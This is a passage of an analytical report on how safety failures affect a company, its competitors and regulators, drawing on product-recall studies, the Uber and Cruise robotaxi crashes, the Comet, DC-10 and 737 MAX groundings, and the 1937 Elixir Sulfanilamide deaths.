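The best-known study of recalls, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), found that rivals usually lost value when a competitor recalled a drug or car, even though a faulty product would seem to help them win customers. The 1984 conference version covers 32 drug recalls between 1974 and 1982. In the two weeks around a recall, the company responsible lost an average of 6.1% of its value, about twelve times the estimated direct cost of the recall. A group of about fifty other drug manufacturers lost 1.2%.

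The recall of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, was among the most expensive recalls. In the autumn of 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area, and seven people died. Johnson & Johnson expected to spend about $100 million on recalling and destroying 22 million packages, making new tamper-proof packaging and winning back customers. Its shares fell about 16% in two weeks, a loss of more than $1 billion.

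Barnett and King cite a 1989 estimate by Mitchell that companies selling over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after the poisonings. Even if that total includes Johnson & Johnson, its competitors together lost more than it did. People had good reason to see the danger as common to the industry, because the cause was tampering rather than a bad batch, and a stranger could have tampered with any company's product on a shop shelf. Competitors could also expect to pay for safer packaging of their own.

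Rivals' losses after an ordinary recall are harder to explain. In his comment on the conference version, Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, calculated that each $1 of direct costs came with losses of about $12 for the responsible company's shareholders and perhaps $25 to $50 for shareholders of other drug manufacturers. He doubted that a recall could reduce demand for a whole industry's products by that much, and took seriously the possibility that investors were overreacting. If the losses had been permanent, 32 recalls would have wiped out more than a quarter of the industry's value in nine years.

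Jarrell and Peltzman studied 116 large car recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981. The company that recalled its cars lost an average of 1.6% over eleven trading days, and its two competitors lost 1.0%. General Motors lost more from its competitors' recalls than from its own. But the losses to competitors came entirely from 1975 to 1981, when they averaged 2.4%. From 1967 to 1974, competitors had a small gain that could easily have been due to chance.

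In the later years, American carmakers' shares were also falling in weeks without a recall. Jarrell and Peltzman argued that this decline was too small to explain the result. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) reexamined the car recalls and found much weaker evidence that they cost shareholders money. The car result is therefore a poor basis for any general claim about rivals.

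A larger and more recent study, *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, found the opposite effect on rivals. It covers 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014. The companies responsible lost value, as in the earlier work, but their rivals made short-term gains.

The findings may conflict because Jarrell and Peltzman chose serious cases. More than half of their drug recalls were in the most hazardous official class, which made up less than 2% of the government's drug citations in the 1970s. Customers may switch brands after a routine recall but become wary of the whole category after a frightening one. That would match what Ho and colleagues found for small and large air crashes, though no study covered here has tested it directly on recalls.

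### What share prices leave out

Even a real average effect is a poor guide to what will happen to any one company. Barnett and King's models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in chemical companies' returns after accidents. The five-day returns in their sample had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, about nine times the 1.1% average loss in the years after Bhopal.

Share prices also understate the cost of accidents that investors expect. Jarrell and Peltzman show why with a simple formula. If a recall costs a company K, and investors had already put its probability at p, then the fall in value when it happens is

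fall in value = (1 − p) × K

because the price already allowed for the rest. They estimated p at about 0.1 for a large car recall in any two-week period, which would raise the average cost from 1.6% of the company's value to about 1.8%. The correction is small there, but it grows with p. If investors were 60% sure that an accident was coming, the fall would reveal only 40% of its cost. The same reasoning applies to a rival's losses, so an industry in which accidents are common may appear to suffer little from each one.

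Sales figures can cover the unlisted companies that event studies leave out. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) used sales to study the toy recalls of 2007. The US product safety agency issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, and most of the toy recalls were for high levels of lead. Over the following Christmas season, sales of the types of toys involved fell by more than average.

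Other consequences take too long for an event study to capture. Stern's *Product Recalls and New Product Development* found that in the American medical device industry, a recall slows the responsible company's development of new products and speeds up its competitors'. A competitor may not benefit until years later, when its new device goes on sale. New rules can also take time. The toy recalls of 2007 led to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008.

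## Why did crashes end Uber's and Cruise's driverless programmes but not the industry?

After each crash, the authorities suspended one company and left its competitors on the road. Uber and Cruise's owner, General Motors, not the authorities, later closed the programmes for good, when both were still losing large sums. Competitors faced delays, public distrust and eventually new rules, but some had owners willing to keep funding them.

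### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving test car. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was watching a television show on a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds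 before impact, a built-in delay of one second used up most of the remaining time. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless braking, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes during automated driving.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Most of these faults were specific to Uber, though any company that relies on a person to watch a machine for hours has some reason to worry about inattention.

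Uber halted its tests in every city straight after the crash. Eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's right to test in the state, but took no action against other companies. Toyota and the chip maker Nvidia paused their tests on public roads, and the start-up nuTonomy paused in Boston at the city's request. Waymo and Cruise kept testing.

Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December on a much smaller scale. In December 2020, two years and nine months after the crash, it agreed to hand its driverless unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Uber also agreed to invest $400 million in Aurora and received a stake of about 26%.

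### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise was in trouble before its most serious crash. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand in San Francisco. Within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, and one had collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, could then only suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV instead negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

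On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and almost at once began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

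By the time Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its staff knew about the dragging. What outsiders learned depended on who they were:

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| October 3 | San Francisco officials | Showed the full video and discussed it |
| October 3 | The DMV | Did not raise it, and the DMV says it learned of it from another agency |
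| October 3 | Journalists | Showed a video that stopped at the moment of impact |
| October 3 and 11 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Left it out of two written reports |
| October 13–16 | The DMV | Shared the full video |
| November 2 | NHTSA | Included it in a third report, alongside a recall of 950 vehicles |

Cruise's lawyers attributed part of the failure on October 3 to a poor internet connection during the video call with the DMV. But Koopman notes that two senior employees had approved a draft of the first federal report that left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

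California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on October 24, 2023, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV cited the vehicles' performance, as Automotive Fleet reported, and a rule against misrepresenting safety information, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Cruise's chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

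Koopman says Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. The timing fits this view, because the DMV let Cruise keep driving for three weeks and acted only after it had seen the full video. But the crash was also serious. The robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, and after hitting her it set off again within about a twentieth of a second, without waiting for a remote operator.

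The DMV might therefore have suspended Cruise even if the company had been open from the start. In 2021 the DMV suspended the start-up Pony.ai after a much less serious accident, in which a test car hit a road divider and a sign. Koopman's evidence is also incomplete, because the lawyers Cruise hired did not interview anyone at the DMV. The concealment probably mattered most afterwards, when Cruise needed regulators to believe that its cars were fixed.

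General Motors at first kept funding Cruise. It put in another $850 million in June 2024, and Cruise cars returned to the roads of a few cities outside California with human drivers. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It kept some of the technology to improve driver assistance in its ordinary cars.

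### What competitors lost and gained

The fatal crash in Tempe made people more afraid of self-driving cars in general. In American Automobile Association surveys, the share of American drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after the Tempe crash and a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. It was still 71% early the next year.

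The Cruise crash had no such visible effect. The association's figure was already 68% at the start of 2023, months before the crash, then 66% a year later and 61% in 2025. The wording had changed slightly by 2025, but the direction is clear. A national survey may miss local feeling, though, and few Americans outside a handful of cities had ever seen a robotaxi.

Trust remains modest even where people see the cars every day. The California State Assembly paper cites a University of California, Berkeley, survey in which 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted driverless cars, compared with 72.5% of people who rode in them. People who distrust the cars are less likely to ride in them, so the gap does not prove that riding in one builds trust.

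The crashes did not put investors off for long. Ten weeks after Herzberg's death, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. Waymo started a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs, close to Tempe, in December 2018, and raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, a year after the Cruise crash. The strongest companies could still raise money, but we can't tell from these deals how much weaker ones would have raised if the crashes had never happened.

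Cruise's problems caused some trouble for Waymo. After incidents involving Cruise in August 2023, San Francisco officials asked the state to reconsider the expansion it had granted to both companies, according to The Robot Report. In February 2024, after local governments objected, the Public Utilities Commission put on hold for up to 120 days Waymo's application to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. It approved the application on March 1, so the delay lasted only weeks.

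Waymo's gain was much larger. The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits* called the suspension a major victory for Waymo, which became the only company allowed to offer a robotaxi service in the state. Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in California by November 2025, when the DMV enlarged the company's permit area to cover the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since Waymo had been developing its cars for longer than Cruise had. But Cruise had been its main competitor in San Francisco, and passengers there had no other robotaxi service to switch to.

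### Rules for one company and rules for all

Permits make it easier for a government to single out one company. A California permit belongs to one company, and to suspend it the DMV needs evidence about that company's cars or conduct, but doesn't have to decide whether driverless cars in general are safe. Barnett and King's point that officials often find a uniform rule easier to administer applies less here, because the DMV already has to deal with each company separately. Arizona had no comparable permit system in 2018, but Ducey was still able to suspend Uber alone.

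Rules for the whole industry came more slowly. California's first regulations for testing without a driver took effect on April 2, 2018, 15 days after Herzberg's death, but the state had completed them before the crash and did not postpone them. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

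In June 2021 NHTSA ordered all makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The order also covers driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, so the Tempe crash was at most one of its causes. A bill that would have allowed many more driverless cars on American roads died in the Senate in 2018. Several senators had raised safety objections before the crash, so the bill might have failed anyway.

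California's later rules are more closely connected to Cruise. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777 in response to complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. The California DMV published draft regulations that August and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026, two and a half years after the dragging. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists what every operator now has to do. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an order. They must also prepare a structured argument that their vehicles and operations are safe, and complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for a car, or 500,000 for a heavy truck.

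Such requirements burden Waymo less than a newcomer. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so it can easily meet a threshold of 50,000. The regulations also allowed heavy driverless trucks, which the state had previously banned, so they did not only penalise the industry.

They also made it easier to punish one company without shutting it down. The DMV can now limit an operator's fleet size, hours or types of road, and the California State Assembly paper notes that these powers mirror the voluntary cuts the DMV arranged with Cruise in August 2023. A company that misbehaves is therefore more likely than before to face some restriction, but less likely to lose its whole business at once.

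### The ban on Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026 test whether the authorities would still separate one company from the rest of the industry when the market leader was at fault. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

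In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides because its cars kept driving into construction zones. In June it recalled thousands of robotaxis for a software fix, after NHTSA counted 13 such cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Freeway service resumed later in the year, but on November 5 three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

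On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on every freeway in California, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because earlier corrective measures and restrictions had failed. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It could still operate without drivers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

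The order changed only Waymo's permits, so it did not restrict Tesla or Amazon's Zoox. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it also had no force outside California. Waymo itself extended the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it had offered freeway rides. That was a sensible precaution if its cars use much the same software everywhere, and it may also have made regulators in other states less likely to issue their own orders.

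The ban is only a weak test of whether regulators would spare competitors, because there was little competition to spare. In June 2026 the California State Assembly paper described Waymo as the only company with a permit for commercial driverless service in the state. Federal regulators could have held Waymo's problems against a competitor but did not. On July 30, the month after Waymo's recall, NHTSA cleared Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels once it had state and local approval. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports a limit of 2,500 such vehicles over two years.

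City politicians were less inclined to distinguish between companies. On September 14, 2026, San Diego's council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) notes that the resolution covered driverless cars in general, and the campaign behind it named Zoox and Tesla as well as Waymo. The resolution could not restrict any company by itself because the state issues the permits.

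San Diego's council passed its resolution two months before the freeway ban, so the ban cannot have caused it. Transport workers and labour leaders joined the campaign, and they have reasons to oppose all driverless cars, whatever any one company's safety record. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials renewed the call for local control after the ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. In this case, one company's failures gave an argument to people who already wanted to restrict the whole industry.

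### Why the owners gave up

Concealment, financial losses and competition from a safer company could each explain why Uber and Cruise left the business. Comparing the two with companies that left without a serious crash, and with companies that had trouble and stayed, helps distinguish these explanations.

| Company | What went wrong | Concealment | Action by the authorities | What happened to the programme |
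|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | None established | Arizona suspended its tests | Transferred to Aurora, deal agreed in 2020 |
| Cruise | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | Admitted a false federal report | California suspended its driverless permits | General Motors withdrew funding in 2024 |
| Pony.ai | A test car hit a divider and a sign in 2021 | None reported | California suspended its permit, then restored it with a safety driver | Left California and operates in China |
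| Lyft | No comparable crash | None reported | None | Sold to a Toyota subsidiary, deal agreed in 2021 |
| Argo AI | No comparable crash | None reported | None | Ford and Volkswagen closed it in 2022 |
| Waymo | Repeated entry into construction zones in 2026 | None reported | California banned its driverless freeway trips | Continues on city streets |

Concealment can't be the whole explanation, because Uber gave up its programme without any finding that it had hidden the Tempe crash from investigators. Concealment may explain why Cruise's programme ended sooner, with General Motors withdrawing 14 months after Cruise's crash, less than half the time Uber took. But Cruise was also spending far more, so it's impossible to tell from two cases how much of the difference was due to concealment.

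Financial losses are an explanation that fits more of the cases. Lyft and the owners of Argo AI gave up without a serious crash, because the technology was expensive and profits were years away. Uber's self-driving unit and other experimental projects lost about $500 million in 2019, and the pandemic then cut demand for Uber's ordinary rides. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, or roughly $225 million a month. A suspension makes such losses harder to bear because it delays the income meant to cover them. Both crashes therefore probably hastened a decision that the owners might have reached eventually.

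A competitor with a better record gives a company more reason to quit and protects the rest of the industry from blame. In the week after Herzberg's death, *The New York Times* reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo had reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but the gap was wide enough to suggest that Uber was behind. It also gave officials a reason to blame Uber alone rather than the whole industry. For an owner, though, a competitor's lead is partly a financial problem, because it lowers the expected profit from catching up. General Motors mentioned cost and competition in the same announcement, and the record doesn't show how much each mattered.

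The surviving industry is more concentrated. In June 2026, 36 companies held California permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58, though crashes were only one of several reasons for the decline. Restricting one company at a time does less to protect the rest of the industry when that company provides most of the service. The ban on freeway trips applied only to Waymo, but it left Californians with hardly any other driverless cars to ride in on freeways.

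## What did aircraft design failures cost the maker, its rivals and the regulator?

The harm a dangerous design does to its maker has depended more on whether airlines could buy another aircraft than on how much the maker was to blame. De Havilland lost Britain's lead in jet airliners after two of its Comets broke up in 1954, although an official inquiry cleared it of blame. Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, yet the MAX became its best-selling aircraft. Airlines and passengers kept flying in both cases.

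| Aircraft | Deaths in the crashes that led to its grounding | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet | 56, in two crashes in 1954 | Four and a half years, until a redesigned version was ready |
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 | 273, in one crash in 1979 | 37 days in the United States |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346, in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 | 20 months in the United States, almost four years in China |

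### The Comet

The Comet was the world's first jet airliner, and when it entered service in May 1952 American manufacturers had nothing like it. On January 10, 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people, and its British operator grounded the rest. De Havilland, the maker, modified the aircraft to deal with every cause its engineers could imagine, but they did not think of metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed in March, and passengers filled every seat on the first one, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the authorities withdrew the model's certificate.

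The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, describes in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* how investigators found the cause. They put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, although de Havilland had expected one to last 10,000. The company's test cabin had survived 16,000, but only because engineers had first subjected it to double the normal pressure. That had permanently stretched the metal at the weakest points, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet carrying passengers.

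The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) concluded that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice and "cannot be blamed" for trusting its tests. The inquiry also rejected a proposal to replace or duplicate inspection by manufacturers' own staff, reasoning that the producer must remain responsible for quality and that a second set of inspectors would add expense without improving safety.

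Competitors gained time and knowledge. In 1954 TIME reported that the Comet halt had eased the worst of the pressure on Boeing and Douglas, which were both developing jets. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* recounts that De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with foreign organisations. Because of De Havilland's mistake, British rules from July 1956 required every company seeking approval to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin that engineers had not already used for strength tests.

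The redesigned Comet 4 and Boeing's 707 both entered service in October 1958. De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, while Boeing built 855 of the 707. Boeing's prototype was well under way before the Naples crash and first flew three months after it, so the crashes did not create this competitor. The 707 also carried more than three times as many passengers as the first Comet, so it would probably have outsold the Comet eventually even without the crashes. But De Havilland lost several years in which it might have been almost the only company selling jets. Airlines could wait because they still had propeller aircraft that worked.

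### The DC-10

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine during takeoff from Chicago. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* explains that the engine cut hydraulic lines as it tore away. Panels on the front of the left wing, which help it keep lift at low speed, then retracted, and the wing stalled.

The manufacturer was only partly at fault. According to The Air Current, the accident is remembered in aviation history as the result of a faulty maintenance procedure, devised by airlines, that had damaged the engine's mounting. But the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) also lists weaknesses in the design of the mounting and the wing panels as contributing factors. McDonnell Douglas had less of an excuse for an earlier crash in 1974, when a poorly designed cargo door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The same weakness had caused a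 nonfatal accident two years before.

The FAA at first opposed grounding the DC-10, and an association of airline passengers sued to force the agency to do so. Inspectors then found cracks in the engine mountings of other DC-10s. On June 6 the FAA suspended the model's type certificate, the design approval that every aircraft of that model depends on. The order grounded 138 aircraft at eight American airlines, and foreign authorities followed. McDonnell Douglas called the order "an extreme and unwarranted act".

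The Air Current describes McDonnell Douglas as still reeling a year after the DC-10 returned to service. The company kept making the DC-10 for most of the 1980s but sold few to airlines. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the 1979 crash, because a recession also cut demand for large aircraft. The closest competitor, Lockheed's TriStar, did not benefit much. Lockheed announced in 1981 that it would stop making the TriStar, and left the airliner business. McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, far too long after the crash for the merger to be attributed to it.

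### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down to prevent a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On October 29, 2018, a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

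Foreign regulators had followed the FAA in 1979, but this time they didn't wait for it. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United States on March 13. Regulators had usually relied heavily on checks by the country where an aircraft was designed, but many no longer trusted the FAA's checks of the MAX. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but European regulators did their own review and test flights and didn't clear it until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. The FAA's loss of credibility cost Boeing money because American approval no longer reopened the whole market.

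Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion and in 2019 made its first annual loss since 1997 (AVweb, *Boeing: MAX Costs To Exceed $18 Billion*). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2020) expected at least $21 billion, not counting the cost of stopping and restarting production. Boeing delivered 380 airliners in 2019, less than half the previous year's total. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

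Boeing also lost some orders. Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, asked to cancel its 49 undelivered aircraft because its passengers had lost trust in the MAX, according to Fortune (2019). Boeing's 2019 orders for all airliners totalled minus 87 after cancellations and changes. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, though the pandemic had by then sharply reduced air travel, and contracts often let a buyer leave without penalty once an aircraft was a year late. But in January 2020, with the MAX still grounded, Boeing had more than 5,400 airliners on order.

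Airbus gained surprisingly few orders. Its net orders rose 3%, from 747 in 2018 to 768 in 2019, according to One Mile at Time's *Boeing Had Negative 87 Net Plane Orders In 2019*, although Boeing, its only large competitor, was having its worst year for decades. Airbus already had about 6,000 unfilled orders for its competing A320 family and was making around 60 a month, so a new customer could expect to wait about eight years. Investors still saw an advantage, and Airbus's shares rose 57% between the start of 2019 and late July, according to the Washington Examiner's *737 MAX grounding drives $2.9 billion loss for Boeing*. Part of that advantage was in deliveries, where Airbus overtook Boeing in 2019 and stayed ahead for years.

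### Buyers who had nowhere else to go

Boeing stayed in business because its customers could not easily switch to another supplier. An airline that cancelled a MAX order gave up its place in Boeing's queue and joined the back of Airbus's. To use invented numbers, suppose a new jet saves an airline $3 million a year over the old one it replaces, and switching to Airbus means waiting six years longer. Switching then costs $18 million per aircraft, not counting pilot retraining. If Boeing also offers a $10 million discount per aircraft, the airline should leave only if it expects the MAX's reputation to cost it more than $28 million per aircraft.

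Customers in that position can still demand money. In June 2019, while the whole MAX fleet was grounded, IAG, the owner of British Airways, announced that it intended to buy 200 of the aircraft. An article in Fortune (2019) suggested that IAG had probably negotiated a steep discount, and quoted an analyst who had no doubt that the MAX would return to service. Three years later, IAG placed a firm order for only 50, with options for 100 more. Boeing also compensated airlines whose aircraft stood idle. So Boeing paid for its failure mainly in cash and lower prices, and kept most of its customers.

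A company is least likely to lose buyers after a failure when they need the product soon, few other companies make it, and those companies have no spare capacity. Comet customers could go back to propeller aircraft, and Cruise passengers could switch to Waymo the same evening. If Airbus had had hundreds of unsold aircraft in 2019, Boeing might have lost far more orders after the two 737 MAX crashes.

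The US government had its own reasons to keep Boeing in business. Boeing is one of America's largest exporters and a major supplier to its armed forces, and a criminal conviction could have put its government contracts at risk. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the terms of its 2021 settlement, but in 2025 it agreed to drop the case in return for further payments and spending on safety. A judge dismissed the charge that November. Prosecutors may have had other reasons for dropping the case, including doubts about winning at trial.

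Regulators can punish a company when its customers can't. After the door-plug blowout of January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. The cap applied only to Boeing, but it made airlines that weren't at fault wait longer for their planes.

By 2026 Boeing had buyers for more aircraft than it could build. In July the 737 MAX became the company's best-selling aircraft ever (Werner 2026, *737 Max Is Now Boeing's Best-Selling Plane Ever, Despite Crashes And Blowouts*). Boeing had a backlog of 4,870 and a production rate of 42 to 47 a month (Corry 2026, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*). At that rate, the backlog would take about nine years to clear. In November the leasing company Avolon completed an order for 140 of the largest version, the MAX 10, which was the biggest MAX purchase by any lessor (Cross 2026, *Avolon finalises record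 order for 140 737 MAX 10s*).

Boeing delivered 395 MAX aircraft in the first ten months of 2026, 31 more than in the same period of 2025. But it expected to miss its target of 500 for the year, partly because its wing factory could not keep up, and planned to cut about 5% of its commercial aircraft workforce (figures from KIRO 7, *Boeing's 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025*, 2026).

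### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For years the FAA had delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees, as Britain did in the 1950s. The law kept this system but requires the FAA to approve the employees who act on its behalf, bars companies from putting pressure on them, and makes manufacturers disclose more about systems such as MCAS. These rules apply to other American manufacturers as well as Boeing. Boeing's chief rival, Airbus, gets its main approvals in Europe, so the law burdened it less than Boeing's domestic suppliers and smaller manufacturers.

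The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and the delegation system. The FAA published the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024, the month after the door plug blew out. More than three years of tighter rules had not prevented another serious manufacturing failure, though the law dealt mainly with how regulators approve designs, not factory work.

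Another provision barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and a new alerting system would have made them differ from the others. Lawmakers, like airlines, were reluctant to do without Boeing's aircraft, and Congress exempted both versions on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. One was a better way to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, the reading that had misled MCAS. Boeing (2026) lists such a system on the MAX 10, which the FAA approved on October 20, 2026. The model had waited five years for approval, according to *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (Werner, 2026). It still had 1,555 orders, according to *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 for Deliveries With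 1,555 Orders* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Why people kept flying

World passenger traffic grew by about 4% in 2019, even though the MAX was grounded from March. Growth was slower than in 2018, but a weaker economy also held it back. Regulators had grounded 387 aircraft, less than 2% of the world's airliners, and airlines covered many of the missing flights with older models. Each aircraft design has its own type certificate, so a regulator can suspend one design without grounding the others. Permits for driverless cars in California worked in much the same way.

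It also takes an investigation that people outside the company trust. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, so Indonesia and Ethiopia investigated the MAX crashes, and Ethiopia sent the flight recorders from its crash to France instead of the United States. In the Comet inquiry, a government laboratory did the decisive tests. It estimated the stress at the corner of a cabin window at more than 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, an average over a wider area, and at first disputed the higher figure. A company that sincerely believed in its design might not have found the fault by itself.

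Investors make similar distinctions. In *Impact of the Germanwings Flight 9525 Air Crash*, Alcaide, Celani and colleagues (2023) found no significant fall in Airbus's shares on the day in 2015 when a co-pilot deliberately crashed one of its jets.

A flaw found in one aircraft model may also exist in others. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled American manufacturers admitting privately that their jets would have failed from metal fatigue if the Comet had not failed first. They had time to change their designs because their jets were not yet carrying passengers. If several manufacturers had already had jets in service with the same weakness, grounding only the Comet would have left the other jets flying until they also began to break up.

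## Which drug disasters rewrote the rules for every drug company?

Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and Vioxx each led the US Congress to tighten the rules for every company selling drugs in America, and the company responsible survived each time. Regulators also changed the rules because of failures in two early trials, in 1999 and 2006, without a new law. Economists have counted the new drugs that reached patients before and after Congress acted in 1962, so the drug industry provides unusually good evidence on whether stricter rules slow a whole field.

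### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, appearance and smell, but not its safety. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) reports 105 deaths. Many of the dead were children with sore throats.

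Selling an untested, poisonous medicine was legal. According to Ballentine (1981), *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, and with local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

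Massengill's owner denied any responsibility. The company paid the maximum fine, $26,000, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*, though WorldHistory.us' *Origin of U.S. Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* gives $16,800. Victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in damages by October 1938. Massengill stayed in business until the British company Beecham bought it in 1971.

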